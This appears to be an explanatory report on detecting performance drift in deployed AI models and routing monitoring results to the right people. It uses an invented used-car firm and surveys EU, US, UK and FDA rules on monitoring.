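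A paired comparison uses the same cars both times, which removes the differences between cars. Suppose the changes in the estimates have a standard deviation of $250. The average change over 100 cars has a standard error of $25, so a fall of $200 is eight standard errors. The firm would need 13 cars for an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a paired comparison, compared with about 390 in each group if it used different cars.

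With a weekly run, the firm would discover the update after buying at most about 50 cars and overpaying by a total of $10,000. Resale results would take 21 weeks to reveal the update, and by then the firm would have overpaid by $210,000.

Some differences appear even when the model is unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain that a model usually picks its words partly at random, and its supplier processes each request alongside other customers' requests on varying hardware. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that a second AI model used to grade the answers makes its own mistakes. The firm should therefore run the stored cars through the model twice on the same day, before any update, to measure this noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of $200, their average over 100 cars will be within about $40 of zero 95%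 of the time. Because the firm repeats the comparison every week, a CUSUM is safer than a fresh test each time.

The same approach works for yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model has to recognise descriptions that suggest accident damage, and the firm knows the right answer for 200 stored cars. The model gets 184 right before an update and 172 after it, a fall from 92% to 86%. Its answers changed from right to wrong for 17 cars and from wrong to right for 5. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur less than 2% of the time. If the firm compared only the two percentages, without tracking individual cars, it would calculate a probability of over 5% and might dismiss the fall as noise.

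A paired comparison of the estimates alone shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. To find out, the firm has to compare both sets of estimates with the actual repair bills. If the bills for the five cars averaged $1,400, the update removed an error. The firm may still have to act. If it had been raising its offers to make up for the old estimates, it will now pay too much.

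### What a fixed set misses

Continuous testing on fixed prompts can miss this kind of drift, as Anthropic's faults show, although *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, calls it the only reliable defence. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a run of the 100 stored cars will on average include fewer than one affected request. Short, separate requests would never have triggered the fault in idle sessions. Tests on petrol cars can't reveal that the model has become worse at electric ones. The firm should send its test requests through the same software as its real ones, at various times of day, and add new kinds of car as it begins to buy them.

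It should also keep a chart of the live estimates. With 100 descriptions a week, a CUSUM on the average estimate would take about four weeks to detect the $200 fall. The chart is slower than the paired comparison and sensitive to changes in the mix of cars, but it covers requests unlike any in the stored set.

Tests on public task sets can also be too noisy to detect a small drop in performance. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project, prompted by Anthropic's 2025 report, that tests Claude Code daily on part of a public set of programming tasks. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and Claude solved 60% of them, each day's score would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages was in use for four days. Over the 200 attempts made in that time, the standard error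 would still be about 3.5 points, more than the 3-point drop the tracker would need to detect.

The tasks may also be faulty. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the same public set, an automated check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken. If a task rejects correct solutions, the model may fail it both before and after an update, so the result is of little use for detecting drift. A firm's own past cases are usually a better choice, because they resemble its business and the firm knows how they turned out.

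### Fixing the version and asking for notice

Many suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a specific release of a model instead of the newest one. This protects the firm from most planned updates for as long as the supplier keeps the old release available. Pinning would not have prevented the 2025 faults, which arose in the systems around the models, or the 2026 faults, which arose in the product. Requesting a version by name also doesn't guarantee receiving it, because a supplier can redirect requests, as Together AI did.

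The firm should also choose its settings explicitly. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level. Users could still select high effort, but most kept the new default.

When the firm moves to a new version, it should change nothing else at the same time. *AI Assurance* rates a simultaneous change of model and instructions as the riskiest kind of update, because a tester can't tell which of the two caused a difference. Anthropic's release of 16 April combined a new model with new instructions, one of which was harmful. Engineers later found it by testing lines of the instructions separately.

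A contract can require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model, the default settings or any built-in instructions. Notice is most useful if the old and new versions are both available for a few weeks, so that the firm can test both on its stored cars before switching. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get this term. Suppliers also cannot give notice of faults they do not know about. Anthropic, for example, considered the traffic change of 29 August 2025 routine.

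## Who should see the monitoring, and what should it show them?

A notice from a supplier or an alarm on the firm's own chart helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and someone who can act on it. In the car firm, these are rarely the same person. The head buyer may know why electric cars have become hard to sell but can't change the model, while the executive who could halt purchases may not have spoken to a seller for years.

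| Group | What it knows | What it can change | What it gains or loses from the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Sellers, cars, competitors, recent changes in the daily work | Single offers, through overrides | Buyers may like high offers, because sellers accept them; sales staff then struggle to make a profit |
| Model team | Data, code, releases, earlier faults | The model and its software | A fault may reflect badly on its own work |
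| Sponsor | Budget, targets, planned losses | The number of cars the firm buys, and whether the system keeps running | A failure damages a project the sponsor chose |
| Independent reviewers | Rules, controls, faults in other systems | Usually nothing directly, but they can demand an explanation | Little to lose from bad news, and findings justify their work |

The last column is a guess about an invented firm, and in a real firm the entries would depend largely on how people are paid. Suppose the buyers earn a commission of $100 a car, and a 1% overpayment raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 52.5%, as assumed earlier. With 100 offers a week, the firm buys 52 or 53 cars instead of 50, so the buyers earn about $250 more while the firm overpays by about $10,500. The sales staff are on the same team but have the opposite interest if the firm judges them on profit per car.

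### What practitioners told NIST

NIST held its three workshops online in April and May 2025 and also reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report attendances of 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting, which add up to 216, but they also give a total of over 250. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the meetings, and two reviewers sorted the comments into themes. Rao and colleagues don't say how many people shared each view. They were thinking mainly of generative AI, which produces text or images, and less of models that set prices.

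Participants asked who should do the monitoring and who should correct the problems it finds. One wanted to know how monitoring could become more collaborative and less of "a closed technical process". Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and called for "deviation thresholds", limits beyond which a change triggers a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues propose no values for these thresholds. One participant found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

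These gaps are connected, because a firm can't sensibly send the head buyer an alert until it has decided how large an error is worth her time and what she may do about it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary released on 9 March 2026, describes the work's main contribution as documenting challenges and experts' views, so the car firm won't find a ready-made answer there.

Literature reviews have found much the same. Of the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues covered, 30 mention unclear responsibilities, isolated teams or missing skills, almost as many as mention the most common difficulty, finding the cause of a fault (31). Ten sources offer some help, mostly simpler dashboards and better documentation, but the review still lists the handover of findings between teams as an open problem. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44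 studies of how firms put responsible AI principles into practice and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from a running system with human accountability.

### The case for the operating team

Buyers and sales staff know things that the charts don't show. If a drift test raises an alarm because the share of electric cars has suddenly risen, a buyer may have heard that a rival has stopped taking them, which would help explain the change. Staff who deal with the consequences of the system's decisions also have a reason to speak up, as the nurses at the University of Michigan did about the sepsis alerts.

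Buyers won't notice a small systematic error from experience alone, however. A buyer who handles ten cars a week would need more than a year of resale results to detect a 1% error with a CUSUM, compared with 13 weeks if the results for all 50 weekly cars were pooled. A shared chart can therefore show buyers an error long before their own results would.

If buyers can't see the monitoring figures, those who suspect that the offers are too high may quietly lower some of them. This hides part of the error from everyone else, and the firm has no record of the reason.

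Factories have let machine operators keep control charts for decades. Typically, an operator measures a few parts every hour, plots their average, and follows a written instruction if the point falls outside the limits. This suggests that people with little statistical training can use a chart, though it doesn't prove that they find more faults than engineers would. But operators have large advantages over car buyers. They get a measurement within minutes, the cause is often in the machine in front of them, and they can stop the machine. A buyer waits eight weeks for a result that a tax, a coding error or a supplier's update might explain.

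If buyers corrected each week's offers by the previous week's average error, they would only add noise, as Western Electric did with its repeated adjustments. The operating team's chart therefore needs control limits, and a rule that buyers leave the offers alone while the points stay within those limits.

Hundreds of medical trials have tested a related idea called audit and feedback, in which someone measures how often clinicians follow recommended practice and shows them the results. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers et al., 2025), the latest Cochrane review of the subject, covered 292 studies. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The effect varied a lot between studies, and most of them combined feedback with something else, such as training. Feedback seemed to work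 better when it concerned the recipient's own work, compared that work with a benchmark or the best colleagues, and included a specific plan of action.

These trials are better evidence on whether people act on data than on whether they find faults. A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics already knows the right practice and can change her own behaviour, whereas a buyer who learns that the model overpays doesn't know the cause and usually can't change the model. Even if feedback helped the operating team as much as it did in the trials, the gain would be modest. A team that dealt properly with 60 alerts in every 100 would then deal properly with about 66. The finding on action plans is probably the most useful one for the car firm.

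### Why the sponsor needs more than a summary

The sponsor needs to see the monitoring to decide in time whether to lower a growth target, stop buying or accept a loss. Nobody else can make these decisions. At Zillow, staff in one region noticed that too many homeowners were accepting its offers, but nobody with the power to slow the purchases did so.

Sponsors usually get a short summary, which can be misleading. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, describes a fashion platform whose AI system made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. The Monday dashboard showed that margins had risen 8% in 21 days. A larger share of visitors bought something, they bought more at a time, and they sent less back. Three months later, sales were down 40%. Even if margins had stayed 8% higher, the platform would have been earning about 35% less (1.08 ×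 0.60 = 0.65).

The platform is unnamed, so nobody can check the story. Candelon and Andres work for a private equity firm, and Manchon advises chief executives on pricing. They give no figures for competing shops or for the same season a year earlier, so the 40% may not be due to the prices alone. The case is still a useful illustration because it is plausible.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop and 50 of them buy something, a rate of 5%. Higher prices then drive away 400 of the visitors, including 10 of the buyers. The shop now has 40 buyers among 600 visitors. It makes a fifth fewer sales, but the share of visitors who buy has risen to 6.7%. A dashboard that describes only the remaining visitors shows an improvement.

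The car firm's sponsor could get the same kind of false good news. When the model starts to overpay by 1%, purchases rise by about 5% at once. Profit per car sold doesn't change for eight weeks, because the firm is still selling cars it bought before the error began. Two monthly reports in a row could therefore show faster growth and steady profit per car.

A better summary would show the signed error in dollars next to the number of cars, along with when the firm bought them. It would also include an estimate of the error on cars the firm hasn't sold yet, such as the $80,000 that builds up before the first overpriced car sells.

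The length of the reporting period also matters. Over four weeks, a 1% error costs $40,000, while noise typically moves the total by about $23,000 in either direction. Over 13 weeks, the error costs $130,000 and noise typically moves the total by about $41,000. A sponsor who looks at a 13-week total is less likely to demand an explanation for noise or to dismiss a real error as a bad month.

Candelon and colleagues recommend that leaders decide in advance when a person must approve a price change and which long-term measures, such as repeat purchases or complaints, can override the short-term margin. This is sensible whether or not the story about the fashion platform is accurate, because few executives would want to introduce such a rule after three good weeks.

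### The model team and the independent reviewers

The model team needs the most detailed view. It can compare versions of the code, trace a missing field to its source, and reprice a stored set of cars in minutes. If a release caused the error, this team will usually find and fix it fastest.

It shouldn't be the only audience, though, partly because it would be judging its own work. It also may not know which errors matter. A shift in the mix of colours could set off a statistical alarm and cost nothing, while a small error on electric cars could wipe out most of the profit on them.

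Knowledge also gets lost when monitoring stays within one technical team. Leest and colleagues, drawing on earlier interviews and case studies, report that engineers often use their own judgement to set monitoring rules when they deploy a model. A typical rule raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent. The reasoning is often recorded only in Slack or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse it. When the engineer leaves, the alerts may continue for years without anyone knowing why the limit is ten per cent.

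The car firm can avoid this with little effort by recording, with each rule, what it is meant to catch, why the limit has its current value, who chose that limit, and when someone should review it.

Independent reviewers have less reason to hope that an alert is false. They can check whether the dashboard agrees with the invoices and whether colleagues closed an alert for a good reason, so they are useful as a second line of defence. They are badly placed to be the first because, if they looked at the data once a quarter, a 1% error that began just after one review would cost $130,000 before the next.

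Reviewers may also lack the expertise to question a model. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and overconfidence. Another asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Reviewers who report to the sponsor are independent of the model team but not of the sponsor, who has the most to lose from bad news. The car firm's reviewers should therefore be able to report directly to the board.

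### Too many alerts

The most obvious objection to wide access is that it sends more alerts to more people. This could cause alert fatigue, where people ignore alerts because too many earlier ones led to nothing.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. Only about a third answered the open question on difficulties. Of the difficulties they described, 40% concerned the extra work and cost of monitoring, including alert fatigue from false alarms. One respondent complained of "noisy alerts" and found it hard to make dashboards useful "without being overwhelming".

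These answers show that the problem exists, but a sample of about 30 people is too small to show how common it is. Nearly all the respondents were engineers, developers, data scientists, researchers or project managers, so we can learn little from the survey about how buyers, nurses or loan officers react to alerts.

The review of 94 sources includes eight interview studies with 126 participants, among them managers, business staff and specialists as well as engineers. The survey paper describes two earlier interview studies. In one, 13 practitioners wanted meaningful alerts that did not overload them, and they considered drift detection unreliable. In the other, 18 engineers described maintaining a deployed model as repetitive manual teamwork and said that investigating alerts was one of the difficulties. One cause, according to Leest and colleagues, is that without knowledge of what is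 normal in a business, engineers set thresholds poorly and tests that compare old data with new raise too many alerts.

The choice of method greatly affects how many alerts are false. Suppose the car firm watches ten segments and has one real fault a year. If it tests each segment every week at the 5% level, it will get about 26 false alarms a year, so only one alert in 27 will be real. With a CUSUM on each segment, it will get about one false alarm a year, and roughly half its alerts will be real. If two people need a day to investigate each alert, false alarms will take up 52 person-days a year with the weekly tests and about two with the CUSUMs.

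Ignoring an alert is expensive even if staff act on the next one. Suppose staff follow up only half of the alerts, chosen roughly at random, and the chart restarts from zero after each alert. They would then respond to a 1% error after an average of 26 weeks of results instead of 13, which costs another $130,000. The chart should therefore keep each alert open until somebody closes it and gives a reason.

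### Gaming and privacy

Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. Nobody at the car firm can easily fake a resale price, but the sales staff can decide when to sell. If they hold back five cars on which the firm overpaid by $3,000 each, that week's total improves by $15,000, which is more than enough to hide a 1% error.

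The firm can make this harder by showing the error alongside the number of cars unsold for more than 12 weeks. It should also avoid tying anyone's bonus to the signed error. A buyer with a target of zero could offset offers that are too high on some cars with offers that are too low on others, leaving the firm with errors in both directions.

Privacy limits how much detail a widely shared dashboard can show. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work describing a trade-off between privacy and detail, and a warning that times and other details in incident reports could help outsiders identify users. If the firm bought only one Porsche last week, a chart of Porsches shows what the seller received. The consequences would be more serious for a lender or a hospital. A chart for each buyer would also let managers watch their staff, who might then stop reporting problems.

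One simple rule is to hide any weekly figure based on fewer than ten cars. The firm loses little, because a 1% error takes a very long time to show up in charts of such small segments. But these segments can contain large or unfair errors, so the independent reviewers should see their figures, added up over longer periods and without names.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Wide access can also blur responsibility, so adding recipients can increase the number of missed alerts. In an invented example, one named person responds to 80% of alerts, and the firm misses 20%. If the firm sends the alerts to four people instead, each might respond to only 30% because the others might do it. Even if they decide independently, about 24% of alerts will get no response (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

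A system at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, sent warnings to a group of people who generally did not read them. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained an old, defective function. Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and reported the error "Power Peg disabled".

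Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

As the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account on the firm's main risk screen, but the screen was little help. It didn't show the account's limit, so viewers had to know it already. It raised no automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each trade had come from.

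Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident, and its technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also found that either a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring or a second check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

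The Knight case involved neither AI nor drift, and the fault was sudden and very large. Knight needed an automatic stop because even a quick human response would have cost tens of millions of dollars. The car firm loses $10,000 a week to a 1% error, so a person has days to respond. The need for an owner, a visible limit and a written instruction applies to both.

### A dashboard for the car firm

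The car firm can let all four groups open all the charts except those showing small segments or individual staff, but send each alert to one owner first. The table gives one possible design, which assumes that the firm buys 30 petrol and 20 electric cars a week and that the errors on different cars are independent. If the errors share market noise, the firm has to raise the limits.

| Group | Measure | Segment | Frequency | Threshold | Named owner | Permitted action |
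|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Signed error in dollars on cars sold, with both CUSUM balances | All cars; petrol; electric | Weekly | Either balance above $56,600 for all cars, $43,800 for petrol or $35,800 for electric | Head buyer | Order appraisals; pause a segment if the firm seems to overpay by more than $1,000 a car |
| Model team | Average change in the offers on 100 stored cars | 50 petrol; 50 electric | Daily | A change of more than $85 in either segment without a planned release | Lead engineer | Restore the previous version |
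| Sponsor | Signed error in dollars over 13 weeks; estimated error on unsold cars; age and estimated cost of the oldest unresolved alert | Whole firm, and any segment with an open alert | Monthly, and at once if an alert passes the threshold | An alert open for 14 days, or an estimated loss of $25,000 since it began | Executive in charge of buying | Change all offers; limit or stop purchases |
| Independent reviewers | Signed error in dollars, recalculated from invoices for 60 random cars; reasons for closing alerts | All segments, including small ones | Quarterly | Any wrong record, or any alert closed without a reason | Head of risk | Reopen an alert; report to the board |

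Where the table gives a job title, the working dashboard should show the name of the person who holds it and the name of a deputy who covers holidays. If managers add anything to the model's prices, as they allegedly did at Zillow, the sponsor's view should also show the total they have added.

Ten sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues mention the difficulty of linking technical measures to business results, and only three offer help with it. The car firm's task is easier because its error is already in dollars, so the dashboard only has to show whether it is positive or negative.

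The operating team's limits are the CUSUM threshold of five standard errors, converted into dollars for the number of cars in each segment. The three charts together should produce about one false alarm every three years. The model team's limit of $85 is three standard errors, based on the random variation in repair estimates assumed earlier. The team's two daily checks will produce about two false alarms a year, most of which it can identify by rerunning the stored cars. If the firm instead ran tests at the 5% level on the same schedule, it would get about 44 false alarms a year.

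The head buyer can pause a segment only if the firm seems to be overpaying by more than $1,000 a car, which is its planned profit. If the firm overpays by $600 on an electric car, it still earns $400, so a pause would cost more than the error. Appraising the cars first is cheaper, since each appraisal costs $50 and a week's 20 electric cars would cost $1,000 to appraise.

**Age.** An alert is unresolved until someone closes it and gives a reason, and its age is the number of days since it began. The dashboard should show the age of the oldest unresolved alert rather than an average, because if staff close nine alerts within a day and leave one open for 90 days, the average is only about ten days. In the survey of 91 practitioners, 44% said they needed one or two days to find and fix a problem, and about 40% needed three days or more. But many of those problems were slow responses or overloaded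 servers. Two weeks seems a reasonable limit for a pricing error, whose cause may lie in the market.

For example, the balance for electric cars might pass $35,800 on a Monday, when the chart suggests an overpayment of about 3%, or $12,000 a week. The head buyer notes that a large rival has stopped buying electric cars, and she orders appraisals. The lead engineer reprices the stored cars. The prices don't change, so a fault in the model or its code is less likely. After 14 days, nobody has closed the alert, the estimated loss since the alert began has reached $24,000, and the sponsor has to decide. If the overpayment had been 10%, or $40,000 a week, the alert would have reached the sponsor on the fifth day.

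The reviewers' sample of 60 cars is large enough to find widespread mistakes. If 5% of the firm's records are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong record. The sample can easily miss a rare mistake, so the reviewers should also check the largest errors in the quarter.

There is little research on whether people respond well to dashboards like this one. Only two of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review report a user study of a monitoring approach. Naveed and colleagues also distinguish alerts, which software sends by itself, from dashboards, which somebody has to open. The car firm could run its own test once a year. The reviewers could add an invented 3% error to the electric cars in a copy of the data, send the resulting alert to its usual owner, and record how many days pass before somebody makes a decision.

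## What do laws and supervisors require, and of whom?

Probably no law requires the car firm to look for a 1% error in its offers, since the firm is mostly losing its own money. Duties to monitor apply mainly where a decision can harm someone else, as in lending, medicine and government.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 6% of borrowers will default when the true figure is 5%. The bank bases interest rates on the prediction, so every borrower pays one percentage point too much. If it makes 10,000 loans a year of $10,000 each, that is about $100 per borrower in the first year, or $1 million in total. A year later the bank counts about 500 defaults instead of the expected 600. If defaults are independent, this gap is more than four standard errors, so a bank that compares the two numbers will find the error. Do the rules require that comparison, and would the loan officers, who are the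 bank's operating team, hear about the error?

The table gives short answers for the European Union's AI Act, US and UK guidance for banks, a White House memorandum for federal agencies, and the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of them sets a numerical limit on the size of an error.

| Rule | Who monitors | Must anyone look for an error like the bank's? | Must the operating team see the results? |
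|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's provider and its user | Probably, from December 2027, but banks can largely rely on financial rules | Not explicitly |
| US bank guidance | The bank | No, but the guidance recommends it | No, but it recommends involving users |
| UK bank guidance | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | The supervisor expects it | Not explicitly |
| US federal memorandum | Federal agencies | Probably, if an agency makes the loans | Not explicitly |
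| FDA rules | Mainly the manufacturer | Not in general, for a similar error in a medical device | No |

### The EU AI Act: duties of the provider

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The monitoring duties apply to systems the Act classes as "high-risk", which include systems for judging people's creditworthiness but not systems for pricing used cars.

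*Article 72*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risks.

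The provider chooses how to measure accuracy, and a poor choice can hide the bank's error. Credit modellers often measure how well a model ranks borrowers from safest to riskiest. If a model adds one percentage point to every borrower's estimated risk, the ranking stays the same, so a provider that monitors only the ranking could miss the error for years. To detect it, the provider also has to compare predicted default rates with actual ones.

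Providers will get little help with this choice before late 2027. The original act called for the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, removed the Commission's power to do so in order to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit systems begin.

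### The EU AI Act: duties of the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. If the instructions cover only the ranking measure, a deployer might reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to check anything else.

A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a "risk" must suspend it and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. After a "serious incident", it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The act uses "risk" for threats to health, safety or fundamental rights that go beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose. An overcharge of $100 spread evenly over all borrowers is probably not a "risk" in this sense.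 If the same model overcharged only borrowers of one ethnic origin, the case for suspending it would be much stronger, though the act does not specify how much unequal treatment is unacceptable.

If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by following those governance rules. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so the bank presumably still has to report risks and suspend a dangerous system. A bank that provides its own credit model can also build the Article 72 plan into its existing monitoring, if that gives equivalent protection. For many lenders, then, the financial rules will largely determine whether anyone looks for the one-point error.

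Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a lender, which needs a year to learn how many borrowers defaulted and by then could have deleted the records it needs to find out when the error began. Banks subject to the financial rules keep the logs with the documents those rules require.

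### Would the loan officers be told?

The act's rules on human oversight come closest to involving the operating team. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that these people can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A loan officer in this role would have more power than Zillow's pricing analysts, who apparently could not refuse an overlay.

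But the bank is free to organise its own staff, so it could appoint three head-office specialists as overseers and tell the loan officers nothing. Even if it chose the loan officers, they would be unlikely to notice the one-point error by reviewing applications one at a time. A chart of predicted and actual defaults would help them monitor the system properly, but Article 14 doesn't mention charts or totals.

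Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the act. Awareness probably helps overseers catch outputs that look wrong, but not the one-point error.

Article 26 requires the bank to tell borrowers that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but not to tell them later if the system was wrong.

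### When the EU duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The delay covers Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the provider's monitoring duty has therefore applied since August 2026. In practice it can hardly begin before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements the provider must check compliance with do not apply until then.

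Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of an unchanged model are also exempt, even if they are sold after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption is poorly suited to drift, because a credit model can drift while its design stays the same. A bank could use an unaltered model from 2027 for many years without owing these duties, but would have to comply if it replaced the model with a better one. Recalibration, meaning correcting the model's outputs without retraining it, is probably not a significant change in design, but the amendment does not settle the point.

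### US banks: detailed advice, little compulsion

A Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US text on monitoring bank models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued the same guidance that day in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), respectively. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

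The guidance describes two activities that together could find the one-point error:

- **Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, such as 600 predicted defaults with 500 real ones.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change.

If outcomes analysis finds large errors, or "persistent deviations" beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Its response therefore depends on the thresholds it chooses. If the bank lets actual defaults differ from a forecast of 600 by up to a fifth, it would act only on a count below 480 or above 720, so a count of 500 could recur every year without a response. With control limits of three standard errors, the range would be about 529 to 671, and the bank would investigate a count of 500 after the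 first full year of results. Both choices are compatible with the guidance.

The guidance also lets the bank decide how often to check its models, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. A bank can do less for models it considers immaterial, given their purpose and how much business depends on them. The lender's model handles $100 million of loans a year, or a third of one per cent of a $30 billion bank's assets. The bank might decide that the model is immaterial, in which case it may do no more than list the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

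The guidance is also weak on harm to borrowers. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and gives examples such as financial losses and errors in a bank's accounts. A model that overestimates risk by one percentage point may raise the bank's income because borrowers are charged too much, at least until good borrowers go elsewhere. A bank focused on its own losses would worry far more about a model that underestimates risk, predicting 4% when the true figure is 5%. Separate laws on consumer protection and discrimination may still protect the overcharged borrowers.

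The guidance gives the operating team more attention than the AI Act does. It recommends that people who use a model's output monitor its performance, and describes how their feedback can improve the model. It also notes that business managers may question a model, particularly when the results are unexpected. But a loan officer who has never seen the true default rate won't find 6% unexpected, and the guidance does not specifically recommend showing loan officers the results of outcomes analysis.

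It sets a demanding standard for independent reviewers, called "effective challenge". Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. The car firm's reviewers would have less power than this, because they can only reopen an alert or go to the board.

A bank that buys a model, like the car firm that rents its language model, may find that the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The guidance recommends that the bank still do its own monitoring and compare the model's outputs with real results. It does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. If a language model read the loan applications, the bank would have to work out suitable controls from its general risk policies. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about these systems, according to the consultancy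 CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

None of this advice is enforceable, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices", but they seem unlikely to do so over an error that costs each borrower $100.

### UK banks

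The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It is not a law, but supervisors expect these firms to follow it.

The two texts are similar, and both let the bank choose the tests and the thresholds. SS1/23 puts more weight on responsibility. Under it, the board approves the overall approach and a named senior manager answers for it. Banks also need a process for escalating a model that breaches its limits, and controls on manual adjustments to a model's output, like the overlays at Zillow. The statement therefore makes a known error more likely to reach someone who can act, but it doesn't increase the chance that the error crosses a threshold or specify that loan officers should see the results.

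### US federal agencies

If a federal agency made the loans, it would have to follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, including their access to credit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, then monitor it for worse performance and harmful effects. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and how people use it. If a system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

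These duties cover most kinds of drift, so the agency would probably have to look for the one-point error if it developed after launch. A check for changes would miss an error present from the first day. The memorandum requires the agency to train the staff who operate the system and to consult its users. Consultation gives loan officers a way to report concerns, but the memorandum does not specifically require the agency to show them the monitoring results. The NIST report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues discusses many of the same problems but is not binding.

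### Medical devices

The FDA's binding rules on devices in use depend largely on reports of harm. A manufacturer must tell the agency when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer.

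Such a system works badly for small systematic errors. Suppose a program that reads scans used to miss 10% of tumours and now misses 11%. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, it misses 1,100 instead of 1,000. Some of the missed tumours may lead to reports, but no single report can show that the rate has risen.

The FDA has been considering how to fill this gap. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that manufacturers of some AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after release. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure such devices' performance in practice and detect drift. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither step gave doctors a right to see a manufacturer's monitoring results.

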